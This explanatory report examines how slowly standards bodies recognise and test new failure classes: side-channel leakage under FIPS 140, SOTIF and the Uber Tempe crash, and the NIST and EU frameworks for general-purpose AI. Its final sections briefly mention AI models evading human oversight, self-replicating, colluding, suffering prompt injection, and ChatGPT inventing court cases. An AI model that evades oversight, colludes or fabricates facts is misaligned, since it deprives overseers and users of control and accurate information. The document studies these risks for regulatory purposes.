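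Slow procedure does not explain this well. NIST can change SP 800-140F without an ISO vote, and the 2020 version went from draft to final in just over five months. NIST has updated its implementation guidance four times in 2026. On 13 August 2024, it published its first three standards for encryption and signatures that should resist quantum computers, and it added self-test rules for them the same day. But it has not settled on a way to measure leakage.

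### The leakage test in ISO/IEC 17825

On 15 January 2016, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 17825, *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules*. It gives pass and fail conditions for security Levels 3 and 4. The laboratory looks for statistical signs that the device's power use, emissions or timing depend on the secret, and doesn't have to extract a key.

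Saarinen, in *WiP*, a work-in-progress paper from the cryptography company PQShield, outlines the general procedure. The laboratory records the device's power use during many operations, and each recording, called a trace, contains thousands of points in time. For set A it might hold part of the secret fixed, and for set B vary it at random. At each point it then computes Welch's t-statistic,

T = (μA − μB) / √(σA²/NA + σB²/NB),

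where μ is the average power in a set, σ its standard deviation and N the number of traces. T measures the difference between the two averages in units of its expected random error. In the 2016 edition a device failed if T went above 4.5 or below −4.5 at any point.

Suppose each set has 5,000 traces, the averages at one point are 50.10 and 50.00 units, and both standard deviations are 1. The denominator is √(1/5,000 + 1/5,000) = 0.02, so T = 0.10/0.02 = 5 and the device fails. If the averages differed by only 0.08, T would be 4 and that point would pass.

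Unlike a list of known attacks, this design checks for a dependence that many attacks exploit, so it can catch a device that is vulnerable to an attack nobody has published yet. But the main test checks only for leaks visible at a single point in time. The 2016 edition mentioned more advanced methods, such as attacks that combine several points, but did not require laboratories to test for them. It also said that new channels such as light and sound might appear, and it included an annex on emerging attacks, for information only.

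The error rates were a more immediate problem. In *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825* (2019), Carolyn Whitnall and Elisabeth Oswald objected that the standard did not account for the number of points tested. A device with no leak has about a 7 in a million chance of crossing the threshold at any one point, but with 100,000 independent points the chance of at least one false alarm is about 49%. Neighbouring points on a real trace tend to be correlated, which lowers the figure by an amount that depends on the device. A laboratory therefore could not tell how confident to be that a device that failed the test had a leak.

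The fixed number of traces causes the opposite error. The 2016 edition used 10,000 traces at Level 3 and 100,000 at Level 4. In the example above, a real difference of 0.04 standard deviations would give a T of about 2 at 10,000 traces, and random variation would push it past 4.5 less than 1% of the time. The device would almost certainly pass, although an attacker could find the leak by collecting more traces.

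A 2021 working draft of the second edition addressed both errors. Saarinen reports that it specified the size of leak to look for, 0.04 standard deviations at Level 3 and 0.01 at Level 4, and derived the threshold and the number of traces from the error rates the tester would accept. It also raised the threshold as the number of points grew. With 100,000 independent points and a 5% risk of each kind of error, the threshold is about 5.03, and Level 3 needs roughly 111,000 traces and Level 4 about 1.8 million, each more than ten times the old number.

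ISO's second edition replaced the first in January 2024, after eight years. According to its introduction, the method can give low to medium assurance but never high, because testers see only a device's inputs, outputs and external signals. More sophisticated attacks can still succeed against a device that passes, and the tests do not cover leaks that occur while a key moves between parts of a chip.

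The test is also harder to apply to post-quantum algorithms. Saarinen studied its use on lattice-based schemes, a family that includes the main algorithms NIST has since standardised. A tester might compare runs with one fixed key against runs with random keys, but in these schemes the public and private keys share material. If the public part shows up in the power trace, the device fails even though it has revealed nothing secret.

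Saarinen's remedy is to build artificial keys that differ only in their secret parts, which requires a separate method for each algorithm. The artificial private key may not match its public key, so a tester may need a special way to load it. He also recommends testing the whole algorithm, because a damaging leak can occur at almost any step. Researchers often test selected internal steps instead, but a laboratory working from outside the module may not be able to access those steps. He expected ISO/IEC 17825 to become the baseline for FIPS 140-3, which has not happened so far.

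NIST's caution is defensible because the 2016 test could fail secure devices and pass leaky ones, and a federal certificate based on it might have given buyers false confidence. But even a crude test would probably catch a module with no defences, and NIST has required nothing in its place since 2020.

### The two delays

The count starts in August 1996 for timing attacks and in August 1999, the publication date, for differential power analysis. Starting from the 1998 announcement instead would add about a year to the power analysis figures.

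| | Timing attacks | Differential power analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition delay, to FIPS 140-2 on 25 May 2001 | 4 years 9 months | 1 year 9 months |
| Testing delay for FIPS 140, as of December 2026 | More than 30 years | More than 27 years |
| Time to the first ISO/IEC test with a pass mark, January 2016 | 19 years 5 months | 16 years 5 months |

Neither testing delay for FIPS 140 has ended. The recognition delay for power analysis was short partly by luck, because NIST was already revising the standard when the attack appeared. The ISO figures are the time it took to agree on any measure, and the American delay is already more than ten years longer.

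FIPS 140-3 does not automatically adopt updates to the international standards it uses. ISO and IEC revised the module standard and its tests in 2025, as atsec's *The Publication of ISO/IEC 19790:2025 and ISO/IEC 24759:2025* announced, but FIPS 140-3 still refers to the 2012 and 2017 editions. NIST fixed the editions on purpose so that a change it disagreed with could not enter US requirements through ISO, but this also keeps out improvements until NIST acts.

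### Certificates that expire

FIPS 140 limits how long certificates last. Rambus' *FIPS 140-3 and DPA* explains that the validation programme stopped taking new FIPS 140-2 submissions in 2021 and that certificates typically run for five years. On 21 September 2026 the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to the programme's historical list. Federal agencies should not buy modules on that list for new systems, but they may keep using those they already have if they accept the risk.

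Because certificates expire, a vendor who wants to keep selling to the government must have the module tested against the current standard, even if the product hasn't changed. Improvements to the standard therefore reach old products as well as new ones. For example, FIPS 140-3 has much stricter rules for the sources of randomness used to make keys, and a renewed module has to meet them. But renewal does very little about side channels, because a chip that leaked its key through its power supply under a FIPS 140-2 certificate can still earn a FIPS 140-3 certificate.

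Renewal is also expensive and slow. Lawlor (2025), in a talk for a testing laboratory, warned vendors that validation can take much longer and use more resources than they expect, and that laboratory fees can be significant. NIST charges its own fee for the review. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon security module records at least 377 days in the queue before the final stage in June 2026, including 301 before its first change of status. An Intel module in the same database took at least 341 days, including 250 before its first change of status. The laboratory's own testing takes additional time.

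The first wait, for a review to begin, now seems shorter. On 30 November 2026 NIST had 181 modules in process. Of the 172 it named, 13 were waiting for a review to begin, and nine of those had started waiting since late October. The other four, all from the memory maker SK hynix and its subsidiary, had been waiting since 2025. NIST may not have caused their delay, because a review cannot start until the laboratory has paid the fee. Many more modules were further along, waiting for a laboratory or the programme to answer comments.

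NIST is trying to automate part of the work. ThreatCluster's *NIST Modernizes Cryptographic Module Validation Program* describes a draft guide, open for comment until 1 June 2026, under which laboratories would submit test evidence in a structured form that software can check. This could make frequent renewal cheaper, but NIST would still have to decide what a side-channel test should measure.

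## Automated vehicles that fail with no part broken

A car can hit someone even when every sensor and computer does what its designers specified, just as a chip can encrypt every message correctly and still leak its key through its power use. The main safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, does not cover this kind of failure. Both editions, published in 2011 and 2018, deal with malfunctions.

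Under ISO 26262, engineers ask what would happen if a function went wrong, for example if the power steering locked. They rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and how easily the driver could keep control. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest design and testing. Steering that locks at motorway speed would normally get a D. The engineers then guard against random hardware failures, such as a worn-out memory chip, and systematic ones, such as a software bug.

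The ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe", according to a later companion standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), so it does not require anyone to ask whether a function is safe when it works. For example, an emergency braking system might mistake a road sign for a stopped car and brake hard on a motorway. The sensor, the computer and the brakes could all meet their specifications, so a search for faults would find nothing. The companion standard acknowledges that such a weakness could be called a systematic fault, which would put it under ISO 26262, but the measures against it are different.

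### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
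|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
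| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and predicted its path without them. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay still. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only after steadily tracking an object it had labelled a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one.

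At 2.6 seconds before impact, the SUV was about 50 metres away. Braking at the system's limit of 0.71 g would have stopped it in roughly 30 metres once the brakes reached full force. The software predicted a collision at 1.2 seconds, with about 22 metres left, and stopping in that distance would have taken about 0.85 g, which was above the limit. Uber worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the system to wait one second in such emergencies. It had also programmed the system not to brake hard if that would only reduce the severity of a crash. The SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

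The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have contributed to the crash. They named the human operator's inattention as the probable cause, because she was supposed to watch the road but was streaming a television show on her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators.

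The crash shows that a system can be dangerous without a malfunction, but this danger was foreseeable. Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks. The operators' training prepared them for this, but the software could not anticipate it. Uber later changed the software so that it could expect jaywalking and would keep an object's history when the object's label changed. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on. It had turned that system off during tests to avoid possible radar interference, but Volvo's simulations suggested that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

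### Known and unknown hazards

In January 2019 ISO published a provisional specification, ISO/PAS 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, meant mainly for emergency braking and driver assistance. ISO put a draft of the full standard to a 12-week vote in early 2021 and published the standard, ISO 21448, in June 2022. The full standard covers every level of automation and adds a clause on what manufacturers should monitor once customers are using the system.

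In the standard's terms, a design weakness is a functional insufficiency, and the circumstances that turn it into dangerous behaviour are a triggering condition. In Tempe, the insufficiencies included discarding the tracking history and failing to account for jaywalking. The triggering condition was a person walking a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

The standard divides all the scenarios a vehicle might meet into four areas. The examples below are for an imaginary emergency braking system.

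| Area | Example | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known, safe | A stopped car ahead in daylight | Keep or enlarge this area |
| 2. Known, hazardous | The camera loses sight of pedestrians against a low sun | Improve the system or restrict its use |
| 3. Unknown, hazardous | A combination nobody has tried, in which the car would not brake | Find such scenarios and move them to area 2 |
| 4. Unknown, safe | A combination nobody has tried, which the car would handle | None |

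The work is iterative. Engineers describe the function and its known limits, work out how its behaviour could hurt people, and decide how much remaining risk they will accept. They then look for triggering conditions, change the design, and test it in the known scenarios. They search for unknown scenarios using long drives, simulations and systematic analysis. When they discover a hazardous scenario, it moves from area 3 to area 2, and a fix moves it to area 1.

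Some fixes in the 2019 text are simple. An automatic parking system becomes dangerous when a large object sticks out of the open boot, so the text suggests that the system should park only with the boot closed. In another example, the software recognises a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, then rejects the detection because no pedestrian moves that fast. A second braking system with independent sensing can catch the error.

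Deciding when area 3 is small enough is harder. The 2019 goal was to shrink it as much as possible "with an acceptable level of effort". Only the objectives of each step were binding, so a company could claim compliance by listing them and arguing that it had met them. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that the 2022 edition requires developers to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is sufficiently low. It also notes that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A team could therefore find 90 of 100 unknown hazards and still leave most of the danger, if the other ten happen often or kill people.

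The standard, usually abbreviated SOTIF, gives no figure for acceptable risk. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no values for the number or frequency of hazardous scenarios. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) considers the way the standard specifies acceptance criteria one of its main problems, because the whole testing strategy depends on those criteria. It also finds the initial, qualitative risk evaluation arguably a step backwards from the integrity levels of ISO 26262.

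### Estimating what nobody has seen

The rule of three, an old statistical result, gives some idea of how much a tester can infer from a clean test record. If a system has a chance p of failing in each trial, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n. After n clean trials, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

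Before the crash, for example, Uber's test vehicles had made about 50,000 runs of the Tempe route without killing anyone, so the upper bound was 3/50,000, or one death per 16,700 runs. If every run covered the full 11.2-mile loop, that is one death per 187,000 miles. The rate on American roads is roughly one death per 100 million miles. Uber's record was therefore compatible with a system more than 500 times as deadly as ordinary traffic, though it doesn't show that Uber's system was that deadly.

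A developer would need to log about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a system is no deadlier than ordinary traffic. A hundred test cars that each drive 100,000 miles a year would take 30 years. Robotaxi companies can accumulate miles faster, and Waymo passed 100 million miles without a human driver in 2025. But a company collects most of those miles after release, with passengers on board, and changes the software along the way. Strictly, the count should restart with each new version, because a change that fixes one failure can cause another.

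The rule also applies only if the trials are independent and resemble future use. Probably nobody stepped in front of the car in most of the 50,000 runs. If only 30 runs had involved a person crossing at night, the relevant record would have been 30 trials without a failure, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate for that situation at 10%.

The Good–Turing method estimates how likely the next event is to be of a type that nobody has recorded. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of events. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) traces the method to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on the German Enigma cipher.

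Suppose a fleet of automated vehicles logs 200 surprises on the road: 110 drifting plastic bags, 60 vans parked in the traffic lane, 24 fallen branches, a horse, a ladder, a mattress, a runaway shopping trolley, a film crew and a man in a costume. The last six types each appeared only once, so the next surprise has about a 3% chance of being of a new type. The estimate works because an event picked at random from the log has a 6/200 chance of being of a type that the other 199 events lack.

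Software testers already use the method. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which a program tries to crash other software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. If n inputs have exposed no error, the Good–Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that one remains undiscovered. But the bound covers only errors that the fuzzer's inputs could reach. A driving simulator has the same limit, since it can't generate a horse that nobody has modelled.

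The estimate depends on how finely engineers sort the events. If they group the six oddities as "unusual obstacle", no type appears only once and the estimate drops to zero, although the road is no safer. Because a type seen only once is not well tested, *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to conditions that have appeared fewer times than a chosen minimum, so that engineers can estimate how often a system will operate in conditions it has too little experience of.

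Very small risks are also hard to estimate. If the true chance of something new is one in a million, an estimate of zero is off by only one in a million, but it is useless for deciding whether people will die. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator can keep its error small relative to this chance for every possible distribution of events, however much data it has. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that the basic estimate also doesn't show how likely any particular unseen event is. The 3% in the example could be the chance of meeting harmless litter or a child in a toy car.

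Both methods fail when conditions change. A million miles without a failure in sunny Arizona are little evidence of how a vehicle will handle snow, and no formula can correct for that without data from snow. Rental electric scooters spread through many American cities within months in 2018. A log from 2016 would have contained almost none, and its Good–Turing estimate would have been the same whether or not scooters later appeared. This is the most serious limit for a standard that has to cope with new kinds of failure, because many of them arise when people change how or where they use a system.

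### A reasoned case instead of a pass mark

Some critics doubt that any realistic amount of testing could show area 3 to be small enough. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of a rival standard, UL 4600, has argued that there may be very many kinds of dangerous surprises, each extremely rare.

Two hypothetical cars can meet dangerous surprises equally often yet differ in how much testing helps. Each meets one per million miles. The first car's surprises come in ten kinds, each occurring once in 10 million miles, while the second's come in 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. After 100 million miles of testing, each fleet has met about 100 surprises. The first has probably met all ten kinds, so its engineers can fix them all. The second has met about 100 different kinds, and fixing every one removes a thousandth of the danger.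 Engineers could use a Good–Turing estimate to work out which car they have, since almost every surprise in the second log appears only once, but the estimate would not show them how to make the second car safe.

UL, an American product-safety organisation, first published the UL 4600 standard in April 2020. It requires a developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use. A main claim, such as "the car does not hit pedestrians", rests on narrower claims about detection, prediction and braking, each of which needs evidence and stated assumptions. The standard sets no required mileage, but it lists many hazards and common mistakes to consider. Someone independent of the development team assesses the safety case.

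After release, the developer keeps checking the argument by monitoring measurable indicators attached to its claims. For a claim that the software tracks people reliably, an indicator might be how often an object's label changes while it is in view. In Tempe the label changed more than half a dozen times in under five seconds. If labels had changed as often in earlier runs, as seems likely, such an indicator could have exposed the weakness before anyone died. Indicators such as unexplained hard braking can also reveal failures that the developer did not foresee when writing its claims.

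ISO 21448 now requires field monitoring too. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), this can include checking whether the estimate of remaining risk made at release was accurate. Monitoring doesn't protect people the first time a vehicle meets an unforeseen condition, so the vehicle also needs a way to cope with it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues for requiring an acceptably safe response when such a condition suddenly takes a vehicle outside the circumstances it was designed for.

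Safety cases have an obvious weakness because the company with the most to gain writes them. A persuasive document can rest on poor evidence, and an assessor who shares the company's assumptions will miss the same dangers. At the time of the Tempe investigation, US federal regulators invited developers to submit their own safety assessments voluntarily. NTSB called the process inadequate and recommended that regulators make the reports compulsory and evaluate them. Still, outsiders can challenge specific claims in a written argument, which they cannot do with a bare count of miles driven.

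ISO has since moved in the same direction. In December 2024 it published a provisional specification on AI in vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. The specification extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI, and it also applies to functions outside ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements. The specification therefore relies on an assurance argument written for each project, which the developer must re-examine periodically while the vehicles are in use. It also covers collecting field data, retraining the model and approving it again.

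### How long ISO took

In May 2016 a Tesla with its Autopilot engaged drove under a lorry in Florida without braking. ISO published its provisional specification in January 2019, so the recognition delay was two years and eight months counted from that crash. Counting from the Tempe crash gives about ten months, which understates the delay because Tempe was not the first such failure. The full standard took another three years and five months. It still applies only to series-production vehicles, so it would not have covered Uber's prototype.

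The testing delay has not ended. More than eight and a half years after Tempe, ISO 21448 has no required test with its own pass mark, since each company sets its own criteria. The FIPS 140 delay over side channels differs in that NIST intended to approve a test and has not done so. For automated driving, a single pass mark may be the wrong goal. A fixed set of scenarios would be easy to train for and would not cover area 3, the hazardous scenarios that are still unknown. Without a shared pass mark, though, buyers cannot easily compare two vehicles that both claim to meet the standard.

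Both ISO documents are under revision. A new edition of ISO 21448 has been at the working-draft stage since 3 July 2026, nearly a year before the first compulsory review was due. ISO marked the AI specification for revision in February 2026, 14 months after publication, and dropped plans for two provisional successors. On 7 October it instead registered the first two parts of a full standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions, and *Part 2*, on general requirements. Under ISO's normal limit, the committee has until about October 2029 to bring them to the approval stage.

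## The NIST risk framework and the EU AI Act after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within about two months it had an estimated 100 million users. It abruptly changed what people did with AI. At the time, NIST was eight weeks from publishing its AI Risk Management Framework, and the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. Both documents relied on someone being able to say what an AI system was for, which is hard with a chatbot that drafts contracts, writes software and answers medical questions.

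### NIST's four functions

Congress had asked for the framework in a law that took effect in January 2021. NIST issued the second draft in August 2022, so most of the text was in place before the public had seen ChatGPT. The final version, of 26 January 2023, is voluntary and sets no pass marks. It divides the work of an organisation that builds or uses AI into four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for the system's risks, and write the policies they follow.
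- **Map:** describe the system's purpose, its users and its setting, and work out what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** test for those risks and keep track of them.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, reduce them, and respond to incidents.

Suppose a hospital buys software that scores patients on how likely they are to miss an appointment. In the mapping step, the staff notice that the hospital might double-book patients with high scores, many of whom are poor and depend on unreliable buses. They measure whether the software makes more mistakes about those patients. To manage the risk, they use the scores only to send reminders. Under the governance rules, a named manager can switch the software off.

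Mapping is the hard step for a general-purpose chatbot. The hospital could list the ways one prediction might hurt people, but a chatbot's developer would have to do this for nearly every use of language.

The NIST framework applied to chatbots without amendment because it has no closed list of dangers. It describes qualities that AI should have, such as safety, security and fairness. Under it, organisations should keep looking for unanticipated risks and have a procedure for responding to them. But this breadth gave testers little specific guidance. A developer could follow the framework conscientiously and never check whether its chatbot made up court cases, as ChatGPT did for two New York lawyers who cited six of them in 2023.

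### Twelve risks of generative AI

An executive order of 30 October 2023 gave NIST 270 days to write a companion to its risk framework covering generative AI. NIST published a draft in April 2024 and the final Generative AI Profile on 26 July, the day of the deadline. The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens.

| Risk in the profile | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CBRN information | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
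| Confabulation | False statements that the system presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, or advice on self-harm and crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Energy use in training and running models |
| Harmful bias and homogenisation | Stereotypes, or output that is too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | Users who rely on the system too much or become attached to it |
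| Information integrity | False or misleading material on a large scale |
| Information security | Help with hacking, and attacks on the model itself, such as prompt injection |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work |
| Obscene or abusive content | Synthetic sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent |
| Value chain | Data and components from suppliers that nobody has checked |

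The profile also lists more than 200 suggested actions under the four functions. It came out about 20 months after ChatGPT. The spread of chatbots was a change in use rather than a failure class, so this gap is not strictly a recognition delay. For confabulation, the recognition delay is longer, because researchers had documented language models making up facts well before 2022. All the testing delays continue, because the suggested actions are voluntary and have no pass marks.

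NIST limited the list to risks for which evidence already existed and left out speculative ones that might come with more advanced systems. CAISI later took a similar approach by focusing on demonstrable risks.

Since then, the main effort to revise the framework has aimed to shorten it. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST committed in the framework to a formal review with outside comment by 2028.

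### A European law about uses

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by what their makers intended them to do. The Commission's *AI Act* page still describes the law as rules on "specific uses of AI", and its examples of high-risk uses include scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan, and sorting CVs for recruiters. The makers of such systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The law bans uses in the highest risk category, such as social scoring.

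Under this scheme, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must meet the high-risk rules. A recruiter who pastes the same CVs into a chatbot may get much the same ranking from a product not sold for recruitment. Legislators had noticed this difficulty before ChatGPT. A compromise text of November 2021 covered general-purpose AI, mostly to clarify that such systems did not fall under the Act merely because they were general-purpose. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, the member states agreed on a version that would have postponed detailed rules for these systems. The Parliament adopted its own, stricter rules in June 2023, and negotiators reached a deal that December.

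The EU AI Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 with a separate chapter on general-purpose models. It regulates these models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. All developers of such models have duties such as documentation. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

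The law presumes systemic risk above 10^25 computing operations in training. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of one) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

which is just over the line. The threshold measures size and not danger, but a regulator can apply it without first knowing what the danger is.

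Parts of the Act can be updated without a new law. For example, the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list if they belong to an area already on it, such as education or employment. A new ban, however, requires an amendment. In mid-2026 the EU added a ninth banned practice, the use of AI to make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December. DeepNude, an app that produced fake nude images of women from ordinary photographs, had appeared in June 2019, about seven years before the amendment.

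### The duty to look beyond the named risks

The law's chapter on general-purpose models is short, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a more detailed text, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter came out on 10 July 2025, after nine months of work. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law. Signatories write a framework for managing severe risks, much like the policies several AI companies already had.

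Every signatory to the Code must assess four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others. They start from broad types of risk, which ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, lists as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. They must consider incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models, findings from monitoring their own model after release, and relevant warnings from the EU's AI Office or its Scientific Panel.

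Suppose a developer reads that several banks used a rival's model as a trading agent and all the agents sold the same bonds within a minute. None of the four named risks clearly covers this, so the developer would list "identical trading decisions" as a threat to a critical sector, then examine how such a sell-off starts and how far it could spread. If it concludes that its model poses this risk and that the risk is systemic, it must write scenarios, gather evidence, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. The Code suggests sources of evidence such as literature reviews, incident databases and forecasts, and requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must reduce it and assess it again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must go through this cycle for every major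 deployment decision, such as a release or a significant update.

This design could make recognition of new kinds of failure much faster than waiting for a committee to revise a standard. A company must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. That reason can be a serious incident with another company's similar model. Under ISO's rules, by contrast, a new standard may go five years before its first compulsory review.

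The weak point is the company's own judgement. A company cannot leave the four named risks out of its assessment, but it can leave out identical trading decisions by concluding that they are not a systemic risk. If it includes them, it chooses the test and the level of risk it will accept, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about equally dangerous models. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy of each framework, but the public may not, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a company recognised a new danger.

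The legal definition of systemic risk narrows the search further, because it covers only dangers specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A failure that also occurs in small, cheap models, such as prompt injection, may fall outside the duty even if it affects millions of people.

In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting asked the Commission to update the Code regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in exceptional cases. They praised the AI Office's staff but said urgent deadlines took up so much of their time that "it is nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier. They wanted a special foresight unit for this and proposed 100 staff for the office's AI safety unit.

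The office has only recently begun to enforce the rules. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, through which it could learn of failures that a company has missed or not disclosed. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

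The evaluation methods are also still being developed. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, online in late November 2026, invited experts to a workshop on how to evaluate models with systemic risk. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* announced that the Scientific Panel, whose warnings developers are supposed to consider, met in person for the first time on 23 November.

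### Standards that missed their deadlines

For high-risk systems, the EU planned to rely on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under the law, a company that follows the harmonised standard for a requirement is presumed to comply with that requirement. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, before the law was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025.

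CEN and CENELEC published the first standard for the EU AI Act, EN 18286, in July 2026, more than three years after the European Commission requested the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management systems, so it covers how a company organises its work, not what a particular AI system must withstand. It gained harmonised status on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The other standards were still in development that month.

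The EU postponed the rules that depended on the standards, partly because the standards were late. The 2026 amendment that added the ninth ban also moved the start date of the rules for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the amendment delayed them without making them less demanding. The postponement is easier to defend than the missed deadlines, since without standards each company would have had to guess what the law required.

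The process is also hard to follow from outside. The European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, pressed the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026).

As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models. It treats the Code as a comparable tool, but European Parliament Research points out that only a harmonised standard gives companies the legal presumption that they comply.

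| Milestone | Date | Time since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| EU law with a chapter on general-purpose models | 12 July 2024 | 1 year 7 months |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | 26 July 2024 | 1 year 8 months |
| EU Code of Practice with four named risks | 10 July 2025 | 2 years 7 months |
| AI Office can enforce the chapter | 2 August 2026 | 3 years 8 months |
| Required test with a common pass mark for any of the four risks | None by December 2026 | More than 4 years |

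### What public benchmarks test

A regulator could shorten the last of these delays by adopting an existing test. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked whether popular benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, cover the dangers in the Code. The Code describes 13 capabilities that can contribute to systemic risk, such as finding security holes, and nine propensities, such as discriminating against groups of people. The researchers sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into these 22 categories, and a question could belong to more than one.

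Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, sorted the questions. Human experts labelled 597 of them to check its work. Agreement between the model and the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Kappa discounts agreement that would occur by chance. If two people agree on 90% of items and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.75.

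The researchers calculated each category's share of the questions in each of the six benchmarks, then averaged the shares. The tendency to state falsehoods had the highest average at 61.6%, followed by unreliable performance at 31.2% and discriminatory bias at 17.2%. Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination with them.

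The researchers also decided which categories bear on each of the Code's four named risks, because the Code doesn't link them.

| Named risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN knowledge |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
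| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

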